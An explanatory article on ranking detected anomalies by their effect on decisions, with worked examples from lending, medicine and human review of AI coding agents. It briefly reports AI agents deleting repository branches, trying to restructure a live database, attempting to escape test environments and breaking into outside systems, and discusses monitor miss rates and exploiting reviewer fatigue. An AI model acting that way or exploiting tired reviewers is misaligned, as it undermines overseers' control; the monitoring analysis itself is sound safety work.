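# Ranking detected anomalies by their effect on decisions

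## Why finding an anomaly does not show that it matters

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for anomalies, which are data points, inputs, patterns or actions that a detector marks as unlike what its designers expected. Its uses include fraud discovery, security scanning, industrial process control and data quality checks. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) traces the practice back about 250 years, to statisticians who dealt with odd observations before drawing conclusions from the rest. Anomalies are a small share of all data, but there is so much data that they are still numerous. Some are noise, and others are what the search was meant to find.

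The standard definition of an anomaly is statistical. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". It represents normality as a probability distribution and counts an observation *x* as anomalous when it lies where that distribution gives low probability. A detector can therefore estimate how probable *x* is and flag it when the estimate falls below a threshold. This calculation doesn't depend on how *x* will be used, so it can flag an extremely improbable value that affects no decision and miss a fairly ordinary one that ruins a decision.

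Triage is a separate job from detection: deciding which detected anomalies a person checks, in what order, and which the system only logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports practitioners' views gathered at workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Their remark describes detection without triage, though it does not show how common the problem is.

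The simplest ways to order a queue of anomalies are by how unusual each one is or how often its kind occurs. Impact-weighted alerting instead orders them by decision impact, which is how much worse the decision turns out if people leave the anomaly alone than if they check and correct it.

### From training data to a reviewer's desk

A lender that scores loan applications with a machine-learning model shows where anomalies come from. The lender collects records of past applicants' details and whether they repaid. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its scores fit those records. The model then scores each new application, the live input, and a rule turns the score into a decision, such as approval above a cut-off. The system logs the application and the outcome, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. A monitor checks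 all these steps and escalates some cases to a human reviewer.

The reviewer usually has other work. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who keep machine learning systems running. Besides monitoring these systems and responding to problems, the engineers collected data, ran experiments, and evaluated and released new models.

Faults in training records are hard to contain because they remain after their cause is fixed. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, which retrains its models every few hours or days on the newest data. If the sound fails in a new release of the Facebook app, the features (input variables) that describe sound become wrong, and the ranking of the news feed gets worse. The next model then learns from the faulty data. When engineers repair the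 sound, the ranking gets worse again because the model has adapted to the fault. Meta tests each new model on held-out data before release, but those data probably contain the same fault, so the model passes.

Yet many such faults have no effect on a model's accuracy. A Meta dataset can have tens of thousands of features, and bugs almost always corrupt some of them, but accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant feature is blank or garbled. The Meta team therefore counts a day's data as corrupted, regardless of how they look, only if a model retrained on them performs worse by a margin that an engineer sets. The margin might be a 5% fall in accuracy against the average of the previous seven days. This test still does not directly measure the effect on decisions, because accuracy is an average over many predictions. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning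 monitoring, points out that quality metrics computed offline sometimes fail to reflect a model's effect in the world.

Familiar problems with live inputs include an empty field, a number in the wrong unit, and a kind of customer absent from the training records. Some anomalies reflect real events. Black Friday, for example, raises measures of shoppers' activity, so a monitor that compares today only with yesterday will raise an alert. A lasting change in the whole stream of inputs can likewise be benign or harmful, depending on whether the model's error rate stays within tolerance. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) describes a case in which a search for bad data found various types of anomaly, only some of which pointed to unknown faults in the software that exported the data.

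An anomaly can be an action taken by an AI agent, a program in which a model runs commands or edits files by itself. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives examples from the company's log of misbehaviour by its agents. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another tried to restructure a live database. A monitor can stop such a command before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, which blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

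A search can flag an enormous number of anomalies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Reviewing each for one minute would take a person more than 150,000 hours, or about 75 working years, so Claude reviewed them instead. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Most of the flags were presumably correct, in that the transcript did contain a web address, but a web address is very weak evidence of a break-in. The result is also only as reliable as Claude's ability to recognise a real break-in.

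### Two orders for one queue

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lender handles 10,000 applications a day and its monitor looks for two kinds of anomaly: missing postcodes, and monthly income entered in the field for yearly income.

| Anomaly | Applications flagged per day | Decisions that a correction changes | Checks per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing postcode | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
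| Monthly income entered as yearly | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

The model gives the postcode little weight, so filling it in changes the decision only for the occasional applicant very close to the cut-off. Income has a much larger effect. Someone who earns 4,000 a month but enters 4,000 as her yearly income appears to earn a twelfth of what she does, and the model rejects her. In the other 20 income cases, correcting the error does not change the decision, perhaps because the applicant's debts rule out a loan at any income.

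Suppose the lender has one reviewer, who can check 100 applications a day. If she starts with the most common anomaly, she checks only missing postcodes and corrects one wrong decision about every 20 working days. If she starts with the anomalies that most affect decisions, she checks all 50 income errors, corrects 30 decisions a day, and can still check 50 missing postcodes. Ranking anomalies by how unusual they are might not help her much, because a yearly income of 4,000 is low but possible, and a detector could reasonably give it a modest score.

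Real cases are harder than this one. The example states how many decisions change, but a real lender would have to estimate that number before checking the applications, because a ranking made afterwards would save no work. The example also treats all changed decisions as equal, although a wrongly refused mortgage matters more than a wrongly refused store card, and it leaves out the cost of each check. Finally, 4,000 blank postcodes may have a single cause, such as a broken web form that one engineer can fix in an hour, and the form would be worth fixing even if each application ranked low.

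Decision impact also differs from severity, which is how bad the outcome would be if the problem were real, regardless of how likely the problem is or whether checking would help. For example, an alert for suspected identity theft is severe, but checking it does not change the loan decision if the lender has already refused the application on other grounds.

A case similar to the invented one occurred at Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies. For three weeks in March and April 2022, some of its scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Equifax (2022) stated that, by its own analysis, most scores had not changed, fewer than 300,000 consumers saw a shift of 25 points or more, and only a small number may have received a different credit decision. Newsday,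 reporting a $725,000 settlement in January 2025, wrote that according to the New York attorney general the error lowered the scores of more than 76,000 New Yorkers and raised what they paid for loans. Anyone who ranks anomalies by impact therefore has to settle beforehand what counts as the decision. Counting only approvals and denials would have ranked this error too low, because it would have missed borrowers who were approved at a higher rate.

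### Why rare dangers bring many false alerts

A detector has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it fails to flag. Reviewers experience a third figure, the share of alerts that are false. It depends on both error rates and on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous cases are.

Take a million cases of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 dangerous cases. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. The reviewer gets about eleven false alerts for each true one. In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are true is

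*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*],

which here comes to about 8%. A detector that caught every dangerous case would barely improve matters: ten false alerts for each true one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the ratio down to roughly one to one.

Anyone who assumes that a 1% false alarm rate means 99% of alerts are right commits the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applies this to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems, and concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), estimated that such software would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

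Lowering the false alarm rate usually raises the miss rate. Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's actions with a quick filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. Adding the review cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a rate assumed here only for illustration, false alerts would fall from about 91 to about 5 for each true one, while missed dangerous actions would rise from 66 to 170 per million actions. Because it comes from only 52 cases, the 17% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

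Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what the detector is for. All 4,000 of the lender's daily alerts correctly identify a missing postcode, but only two identify a wrong decision. If the monitor is meant to detect wrong decisions, the other 3,998 are false alarms, and a more accurate postcode check would not remove any of them.

### What useless alerts do to people

People who receive many alerts of little use come to notice and respond to them less. This is called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue, and most of the thinking about it comes from hospitals. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, observe that much research has sorted alarms only into technically true and technically false, such as those caused by a disturbed signal. But a technically true alarm can still require no response, as when it correctly reports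 a brief dip in a patient's oxygen that passes without treatment.

An alert is actionable if someone should act on it. The international standard for medical alarms defines that action as an intervention expected within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. To label large datasets, Klopfenstein and colleagues instead count an alarm as actionable if staff did intervene. The two definitions differ when staff wrongly ignore an alarm, because the records show no intervention and the alarm is labelled non-actionable.

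*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares the two main proposed explanations for alarm fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among irrelevant ones. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. Both can happen at once, but the remedies differ. A hospital would reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts or lightening the work, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

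Ranking by impact mainly helps with overload. It saves people from sorting alerts themselves, as long as the system also withholds the lowest-ranked alerts or lets people stop before they reach them. A reviewer who must still clear the whole queue gains little beyond seeing the important cases sooner. Ranking helps less if the main problem is desensitisation, because people respond less even to a well-chosen alert when they see it often enough.

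Similar worries apply to AI agents. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not establish fatigue, because 97% of the requests may be safe and users may be right to approve them. Establishing fatigue would require knowing how often people approve the dangerous ones.

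Engineers at Meta had an alert for any feature whose share of filled-in values fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that they silenced it and eventually abandoned the method, losing its true alerts as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes to prevent this kind of outcome by limiting each reviewer's workload and triaging actions by risk. Automatic rules would handle low-risk actions that can be undone, and people would review those that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar. This seems sensible, but it sorts actions largely by severity and does not address whether a review would change anything.

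The case for impact-weighted alerting therefore depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can estimate an anomaly's effect on a decision well enough to rank by it before a person has looked. Shankar and colleagues rejected one shortcut at Meta, weighting each alert by the importance of the feature concerned, because many models have no clear importance scores, calculating them is too computationally intensive at Meta's scale, and the scores change often as the models retrain. The second is whether people respond better when alerts reach them in that order. Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unknown whether cutting the number of non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue.

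## The value of checking an anomaly

A reviewer doesn't know what an alert will show until she opens it, so any ranking has to rest on what she can expect to gain by looking. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard used decision theory to calculate the value of a piece of information before anyone has it, by comparing the decision a person would make without it to the decisions she would make with it.

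### What a check is worth

Write *L*(*a*, *s*) for the loss from taking action *a* when the true state of affairs is *s*. Without a check, the best anyone can do is choose the action with the lowest expected loss. With a check, she first sees a result *r* and then chooses the best action for that result. The value of information is the difference:

value of information = min*ₐ* E[*L*(*a*, *s*)] − E*ᵣ*[ min*ₐ* E[*L*(*a*, *s*) | *r*] ].

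The first term is the expected loss of the best action now. The second is the expected loss after the check, averaged over its possible results.

In the lender example, again with invented figures, an applicant enters a yearly income of 4,000, and the lender thinks there is a 60% chance that she typed her monthly income by mistake. If she did, refusing her costs £600 in lost profit. If the 4,000 is genuine, lending to her costs £3,000 in unpaid debt. Refusing therefore has an expected loss of 0.6 × £600 = £360 and lending one of 0.4 × £3,000 = £1,200, so the lender refuses. A phone call that always revealed the truth would cut the expected loss to zero, which makes it worth £360. If the reviewer could confirm only 80% of typing errors, the lender would still refuse whenever the call confirmed no error. It would then lose £600 in 12% of cases, or £72 on average, so the call would be worth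 £360 − £72 = £288.

If the applicant's debts rule out a loan at any income, the call is worth nothing, even though it would still reveal her income. In general, a check is worth nothing when the same action is best after every possible result. The two terms are then equal, because what people believe after a check averages out to what they believed before it. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of this for human review of a model's output. The value of consulting the reviewer equals the expected regret of keeping the model's action once her opinion is known, and it is above zero only if some opinion she might give would make a different action better.

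In the 1990s, flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control watched crowded screens of readings from the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appeared while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) proposed choosing what to display by its effect on that decision. A reading that would not change the action has no value, and showing it can do harm because it takes time to read. They reported that experts and trainees liked the system, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in decisions.

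### A score for ordering the queue

The full formula needs a list of actions, states and results for every alert, which no monitoring team will write out thousands of times a day. A simpler version covers the common case in which the system carries on unless somebody intervenes. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, and *L* the loss that follows if it is real and nobody acts. Let *f* be the probability that a review fixes a real problem, and *m* the minutes the review takes. Without a review the expected loss is *pL*. With one it is *p*(1 − *f*)*L*. The review saves the difference, *pfL*, and dividing by its length gives

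priority score = *p* × *f* × *L* / *m*.

For the phone call, this formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 × £600 = £288. The product *pfL* is the anomaly's estimated decision impact, and the score is that impact per minute of review. *L* includes only the loss that somebody can still avoid, so it excludes money that has already left the account.

Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes and three alerts.

| Alert | Probability real | Probability review fixes it | Loss avoided | Minutes | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
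|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | £10 | 3 | £9 | £3 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.8 | £5,000 | 20 | £200 | £10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | £300 | 10 | £75 | £7.50 |

If she goes by the score, she checks B and C, which takes exactly 30 minutes and saves an expected £275. Going by the detector's confidence, she would check A and C, saving an expected £84 and leaving 17 minutes, too few to check B. Alert B is the most valuable in the queue, but it is a false alarm 19 times out of 20, so a team that judged its monitor by the share of alerts that are real would be tempted to switch that alert off.

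Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use the same score to decide which of a language model's answers people should check before users see them. They point out that sorting by this score is a rule of thumb. Each review must be done in full or not at all, so filling a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, and taking the best value per minute first doesn't always give the most value in total. If we add an alert worth £60 that takes 5 minutes to the example and cut the budget to 20 minutes, the new alert has the highest score, at £12 a minute, but checking it leaves too little time for B. The reviewer then saves £144 from the three smaller alerts, when B alone would have saved £200. The error is usually small when there are hundreds of short reviews in a day.

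A more serious problem is that the simple score compares checking an anomaly only with leaving it alone. Suppose B is a suspicious payment, and the bank can hold it until the customer confirms it, at an average cost of £40 in lost goodwill. The best action without a review then costs £40, so no review can be worth more than £40, however large the payment. B's score falls from £10 a minute to at most £2, which is lower than even A's. The bank should hold the payment and assign the reviewer to something else.

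The score also assumes that a review never turns a good decision into a bad one. If reviewers sometimes "correct" harmless cases, the expected harm must be subtracted from the review's expected benefit. This matters most for alerts like B that are usually false. Review time isn't fixed either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a reviewer who gets only a risk score must either repeat the search for evidence or trust the classifier. Attaching the evidence to the alert would shorten the review and so raise the alert's score.

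The value of an alert also depends on how soon the user would have looked anyway. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) worked out when a computer should interrupt its user about a new email. They took the loss avoided by reading the message now instead of at the user's next check, and subtracted the loss caused by the interruption. By this measure, an urgent-looking alert has little value to somebody who checks the dashboard every five minutes.

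### Likelihood, severity and accuracy are different things

Among the usual substitutes for decision impact, uncertainty has the best theoretical justification. Suppose a system gives each case a probability *p* of being positive and acts on the likelier answer. Its chance of being wrong is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5. If all mistakes are equally bad and reviewers are always right, people should review the cases with *p* closest to 0.5. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) derives this rule from those assumptions. If some mistakes are worse than others, the threshold for treating a case as positive changes. When missing a dangerous case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the cases most worth checking tend to be near it.

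Severity is a poor guide when reviewers can't do much about the severe cases. Suppose the queue also contains alert D, with a possible loss of £20,000, a 2% chance of being real, and a 10% chance that review would fix it. Reviewing it is worth £40 and takes 30 minutes. A reviewer who sorts by severity spends her whole half hour on it and gives up £275.

Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors, with a limit of 144 checks. Ranking by the estimated risk of error caught about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by the full score caught about 144. But about 102 of the errors caught by the full score could be repaired with the evidence at hand, compared with 43 for risk alone. Ranking by severity, even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, caught only about 8 repairable errors. However, the full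 score left more of the severe errors unreviewed than ranking by risk did, because severe errors in this benchmark were mostly hard to repair.

That result depends a good deal on how Park and colleagues built the test. They assigned each type of error a fixability and a severity by hand, and error type also largely determined which repairs counted as successes. When they raised the figures behind their fixability estimates by 0.2, the full score did slightly worse than risk alone. The main experiment also treated every review as taking the same time, so it provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by review minutes.

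Loss of model accuracy is the substitute most easily mistaken for decision value, but a more accurate prediction does not always improve the decision. Using 500 chest X-rays, a model that looked for five conditions, and the recorded opinions of five radiologists, Shah and colleagues estimated how much each opinion improved the model's prediction and how much it improved the decision to treat. When both kinds of error counted as equally bad, the two improvements had an average correlation of 0.48. When an unnecessary treatment counted as five times as bad as a missed condition, treatment required a predicted probability of at least 83%. Predictions were rarely near that threshold, and the correlation disappeared. A detector looking for surprising disagreements would have flagged the tenth of cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, but 97% of those cases had an estimated decision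 value of zero.

Shah and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a fifth of the images for review. When both kinds of error counted equally, choosing by the expected value of the review gave an average gain of 0.164 per image, on a scale where a correct decision scores 1. Choosing by distance from the decision threshold gave 0.144, by expected improvement in prediction 0.092, and at random 0.076. With the 83% threshold, all the gains were close to zero, and distance from the threshold did as well as expected value. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing where the threshold lies, which is easy to find out. These are calculations from old readings, and no doctor changed a decision because of them. The estimates are also sensitive to bias. In one simulation, a bias large enough to turn a probability of 50% into 73% gave about half of the worthless checks a positive value.

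### How far a decision is from changing

A team that can't estimate every number in the score can still ask how far a number would have to move to change the decision. Health economists do this routinely when they compare treatments. *The statistical approach in trial-based economic evaluations matters* distinguishes value sensitivity, in which an estimate moves, from decision sensitivity, in which the conclusion changes. An anomaly detector looks for something like value sensitivity.

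The simplest method is to vary one input until the best action changes. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) give the example of a study of steroids for pregnant women who had a respiratory infection and were at risk of giving birth early. The study assumed that 22% of women on steroids would need intensive care. Steroids remained the better choice until that figure reached 32%. A doctor who doubts the 22% but is sure the true figure is below 30% has no reason to investigate further for this decision.

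The same method works on the queue of alerts. B's score depends heavily on a 5% probability that nobody can know precisely. B ranks above C as long as the probability exceeds 3.75%, and above A as long as it exceeds 1.5%. Below 1.5%, the reviewer would check C and A first and run out of time for B. So she only needs to know whether the probability is above 1.5%, which is much easier than estimating it precisely.

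Distance from a threshold can still mislead, because it doesn't reflect how precisely the input is known. An analyst can allow for this by estimating the probability that the decision would change, which for a suspect value is its flip probability. But Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that this probability is not enough, since a likely change between two nearly equal options is worth little. The value of perfect information about an input equals the probability that learning it would change the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

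A published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer found that surgery followed by radiation gave the best result, 108 weeks of survival adjusted for quality of life. The analysts had judged the decision sensitive to five inputs, but a later recalculation showed that knowing any one of them perfectly was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The most valuable input to know, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, was not among the five. This is one case, and sensitivity and the value of perfect information don't always disagree. In *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, a lung cancer study, perfect information had almost no value for any input except the accuracy of one test in one situation, and that test's accuracy figures also lay closest to the point where the best strategy would change.

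Varying inputs one at a time misses the effect of changing them together. In Felli and Hazen's example, each input alone was worth less than 2.7% of the total, but the best pair was worth 3.3%, and all the inputs together were worth 5.6%. The lender has the same problem with an applicant whose income and debts both look doubtful. Correcting only one might not change the decision, even though correcting both would reverse it.

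### Net benefit

The methods so far deal with one decision or one alert. A team choosing between two detectors, or deciding whether to have one at all, needs a measure for the whole stream of cases. Vickers and Elkin proposed one for medical tests in 2006, under the name of decision curve analysis. It starts from the threshold probability *t*, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. As Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain, this means that she regards missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is then

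net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of people tested.

In their invented example, a test detects 40% of dangerous cancers and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, in a group where 10% have such a cancer. Out of 100 patients, it finds 4 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, each unnecessary biopsy offsets a ninth of a cancer found, so the net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 cancers per 100 patients. Giving everybody a biopsy finds 10 cancers but causes 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero, so the test is clearly worth having at this threshold. But for a patient who would accept 20 biopsies to find one cancer, the threshold is 5%, and the test's net benefit of about 3.5 is lower than the 5.3 from giving everybody a biopsy. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds.

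A monitoring team can use the same calculation, with dangerous cases in place of cancers and reviews in place of biopsies, to avoid choosing a detector by statistical performance alone. Vickers and his colleagues (2023) describe two models for predicting prostate cancer, one of which was better at telling patients with cancer from those without. Neither did better than giving every man with a raised blood marker a biopsy, except for men who would refuse a biopsy if their risk were below about 30%. A model can also rank patients perfectly and still do harm. If a fault divides all its probabilities by ten, the order stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 4%. In a queue that merges alerts from several detectors, a fault like that in one detector would push all its alerts towards the bottom.

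Net benefit can compare two fraud detectors, but it gives every true positive the same value, so it can't rank a £5,000 error above a £10 one. That ranking requires the priority score.

### Where the score breaks down

Some losses have no agreed price. An unfair refusal may cost the lender almost nothing but leave the applicant without a home. Net benefit avoids part of this difficulty because it needs only the ratio of two harms. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* counts this as an advantage in medicine, where the harms are usually impossible to measure. For the priority score, bounds on the loss are often enough. Suppose an alert about a possibly unlawful refusal has a 20% chance of being real, a review would have a 90% chance of fixing it, and the review would take 15 minutes. The alert ranks above C if preventing the refusal is worth more than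 £625, and above B if it is worth more than about £833. Most managers could agree that an unlawful refusal costs more than £833, even though few could name the exact cost.

*A Bayesian decision approach to classify crime scene observations in sharp-force fatalities* takes a similar approach to deciding whether a death was suicide or homicide. Nobody can put a figure on the harm of calling a murder a suicide, so the analysis assumes this error is between one and ten times as bad as the opposite one and checks whether the verdict changes within that range. If the evidence makes suicide 95% likely, the verdict is suicide across the whole range. At 80%, the verdict changes to homicide once the ratio passes four, so the range alone doesn't determine the verdict. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of first-line treatments*, a study of head and neck cancer in China, the value of perfect information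 varied widely, from $656 to $13,494, depending on the price put on a year of healthy life.

Even with bounds, someone must also choose whose losses count. Shah and colleagues warn that a badly chosen or contested measure of loss will steer review away from some groups, and recommend auditing which groups lose review. A lender that counted only its own profits, for example, would spend little effort checking whether it had wrongly refused small loans.

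Rare disasters are hard to score because the score multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion is an expected loss of £1,000, and a one-in-100,000 chance is an expected loss of £10,000. Hardly any monitoring team has the data to tell those probabilities apart, yet the choice between them could decide whether such alerts fill the queue or disappear from it. Sometimes a simple precaution removes the problem, as with the held payment. If an AI agent is about to run a command that might delete a database, and a backup takes a minute, reviewing the command is worth at most that minute, provided that the backup works.

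Where no such precaution exists, a team can set a minimum tier, which is a share of review time that always goes to possible disasters, whatever their score. Reserving 10 of the reviewer's 30 minutes would mean giving up C, which would cost £75 a day if every day's queue looked like this one. Within the tier, she can order the alerts by *pf/m* and leave out the loss, which is huge for all of them. A tier doesn't help with dangers that no detector flags, which is one reason to add some random audits. A tier also gives every team a motive to describe its own alerts as potential disasters.

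The score is calculated for each anomaly separately, but small errors may matter only together. Suppose an applicant scores 612 against a cut-off of 600, and three doubtful entries have each added 5 points. Correcting one or two of them doesn't change the decision, so each has a value of zero on its own and all three rank at the bottom. Correcting all three lowers her score to 597 and reverses the decision. Adding up separate values may also overstate what a group is worth, as Horvitz and colleagues note of related messages, which can repeat one another. Valuing every combination would in principle solve both problems, as Horvitz and Barry observe of their displays, but 20 anomalies have more than a million combinations. They suggested evaluating readings in ready-made clusters instead. For the lender, the natural cluster is everything doubtful about one application.

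Grouping by cause helps with small errors spread over many cases, such as the lender's 4,000 blank postcodes a day, two of which lead to wrong decisions. If each wrong decision costs £600 and a check takes five minutes, checking one blank postcode saves 30p on average, or 6p a minute, far less than any other alert in this section. But if one broken web form causes all the blanks, an engineer can repair it in an hour and save £1,200 a day. Over 20 working days that is £24,000, or £400 for each minute of her time. The group therefore belongs at the top of the queue, even though each blank postcode on its own would be at the bottom. This works only if the blanks share a cause. Grouping by appearance alone could hide one serious fault among thousands of trivial ones that look the same.

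One anomaly can also affect several decisions. The income on a loan application may affect the approval, the interest rate, the credit limit and, once the lender stores it, the training of the next model. The score should then use the total loss across all these uses. Health economists make a similar adjustment when they multiply the value of information by the number of patients it would affect, as *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* does for Chile. They usually know who those patients are, but a monitoring team may not know every system that reads a given field, and each use it misses makes the score too low.

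## Models and testbeds of a reviewer with limited attention

The priority score uses the same chance of fixing a real problem for every review, whether it is the reviewer's first alert of the day or her three hundredth. If reviewers get worse as they work, each alert also uses up attention that later alerts need. Researchers have studied this effect mostly by simulation, which lets them rerun the same working day under many different escalation rules.

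### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewer who approves or rejects the actions of an AI coding agent. A program called a guard screens each action and either lets it run or escalates it to the reviewer. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Many are deliberately hard to judge, such as installing a software package, or deleting a folder in a way that looks alarming but does no harm. Each combination of label and decision has a penalty.

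| Correct label | Cost of letting the action run | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalates every action that reaches a threshold. Suppose the reviewer never makes a mistake and each action is either safe or should be blocked. Escalating an action carries a penalty of 1, and letting it run carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it should be blocked, so escalating is better once that chance passes 2%. The guard rarely separated the actions well enough to put one below 2%, so these penalties favour escalating almost everything. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too.

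Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability depends on *l*, the number of reviews so far:

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the slope is 0.02 and the floor *r*ₘᵢₙ is 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. By the 50th review she catches half, and from the 65th onwards a fifth. Turan varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard let them run or the tired reviewer approved them.

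| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger missed at that rate | Danger missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, 12 more than at the best escalation rate. Reviewing the extra safe actions tires her before she reaches some of the dangerous ones.

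As Turan points out, this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it is a result about a model, not about people. It also depends on the guard being better than chance. If the guard escalated actions at random and the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the day, each additional review would raise the expected number caught, because the reviewer's reliability never falls below 20%. Escalating everything would then miss the fewest dangerous actions.

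Turan varied how many actions reached the reviewer but not their order, which could matter more by the same formula. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees all 125 actions in random order, she misses about half of the 31 she should block. If those 31 come first, she misses fewer than one on average. If they are followed by the 52 that need approval, she misses 37% of all the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at Turan's best escalation rate, and the safe actions at the end of the queue don't add to the misses. In this model, a perfect ranking removes the safety reason for escalating less. But this guard fell far short of a perfect ranking, and an agent often has to wait for an answer before it takes its next step, so nobody can sort a whole day's actions in advance.

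The simulation does not test impact-weighted alerting directly either. Its count of missed danger gives equal weight to an action that needed approval and one that needed blocking, although their values in the cost table differ by a factor of ten.

The labels are one author's judgements. To test how contestable they were, Turan had a language model label the same actions as three personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The personas were meant to differ in attitude, which accounts for some of the disagreement, so the result is weak evidence about how much human engineers would disagree. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas real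 reviewers do. Turan also finds in simulation that an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue, and that escalating fewer routine actions gives some protection.

### Deferring to tired or busy experts

The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from research on learning to defer, in which a program decides case by case whether to rely on a model or ask a human expert. Most of that work treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, but *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets it change. The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. The paper's method, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has already handled and learns by trial and error when to send another, within a limit on the expert's share of the work.

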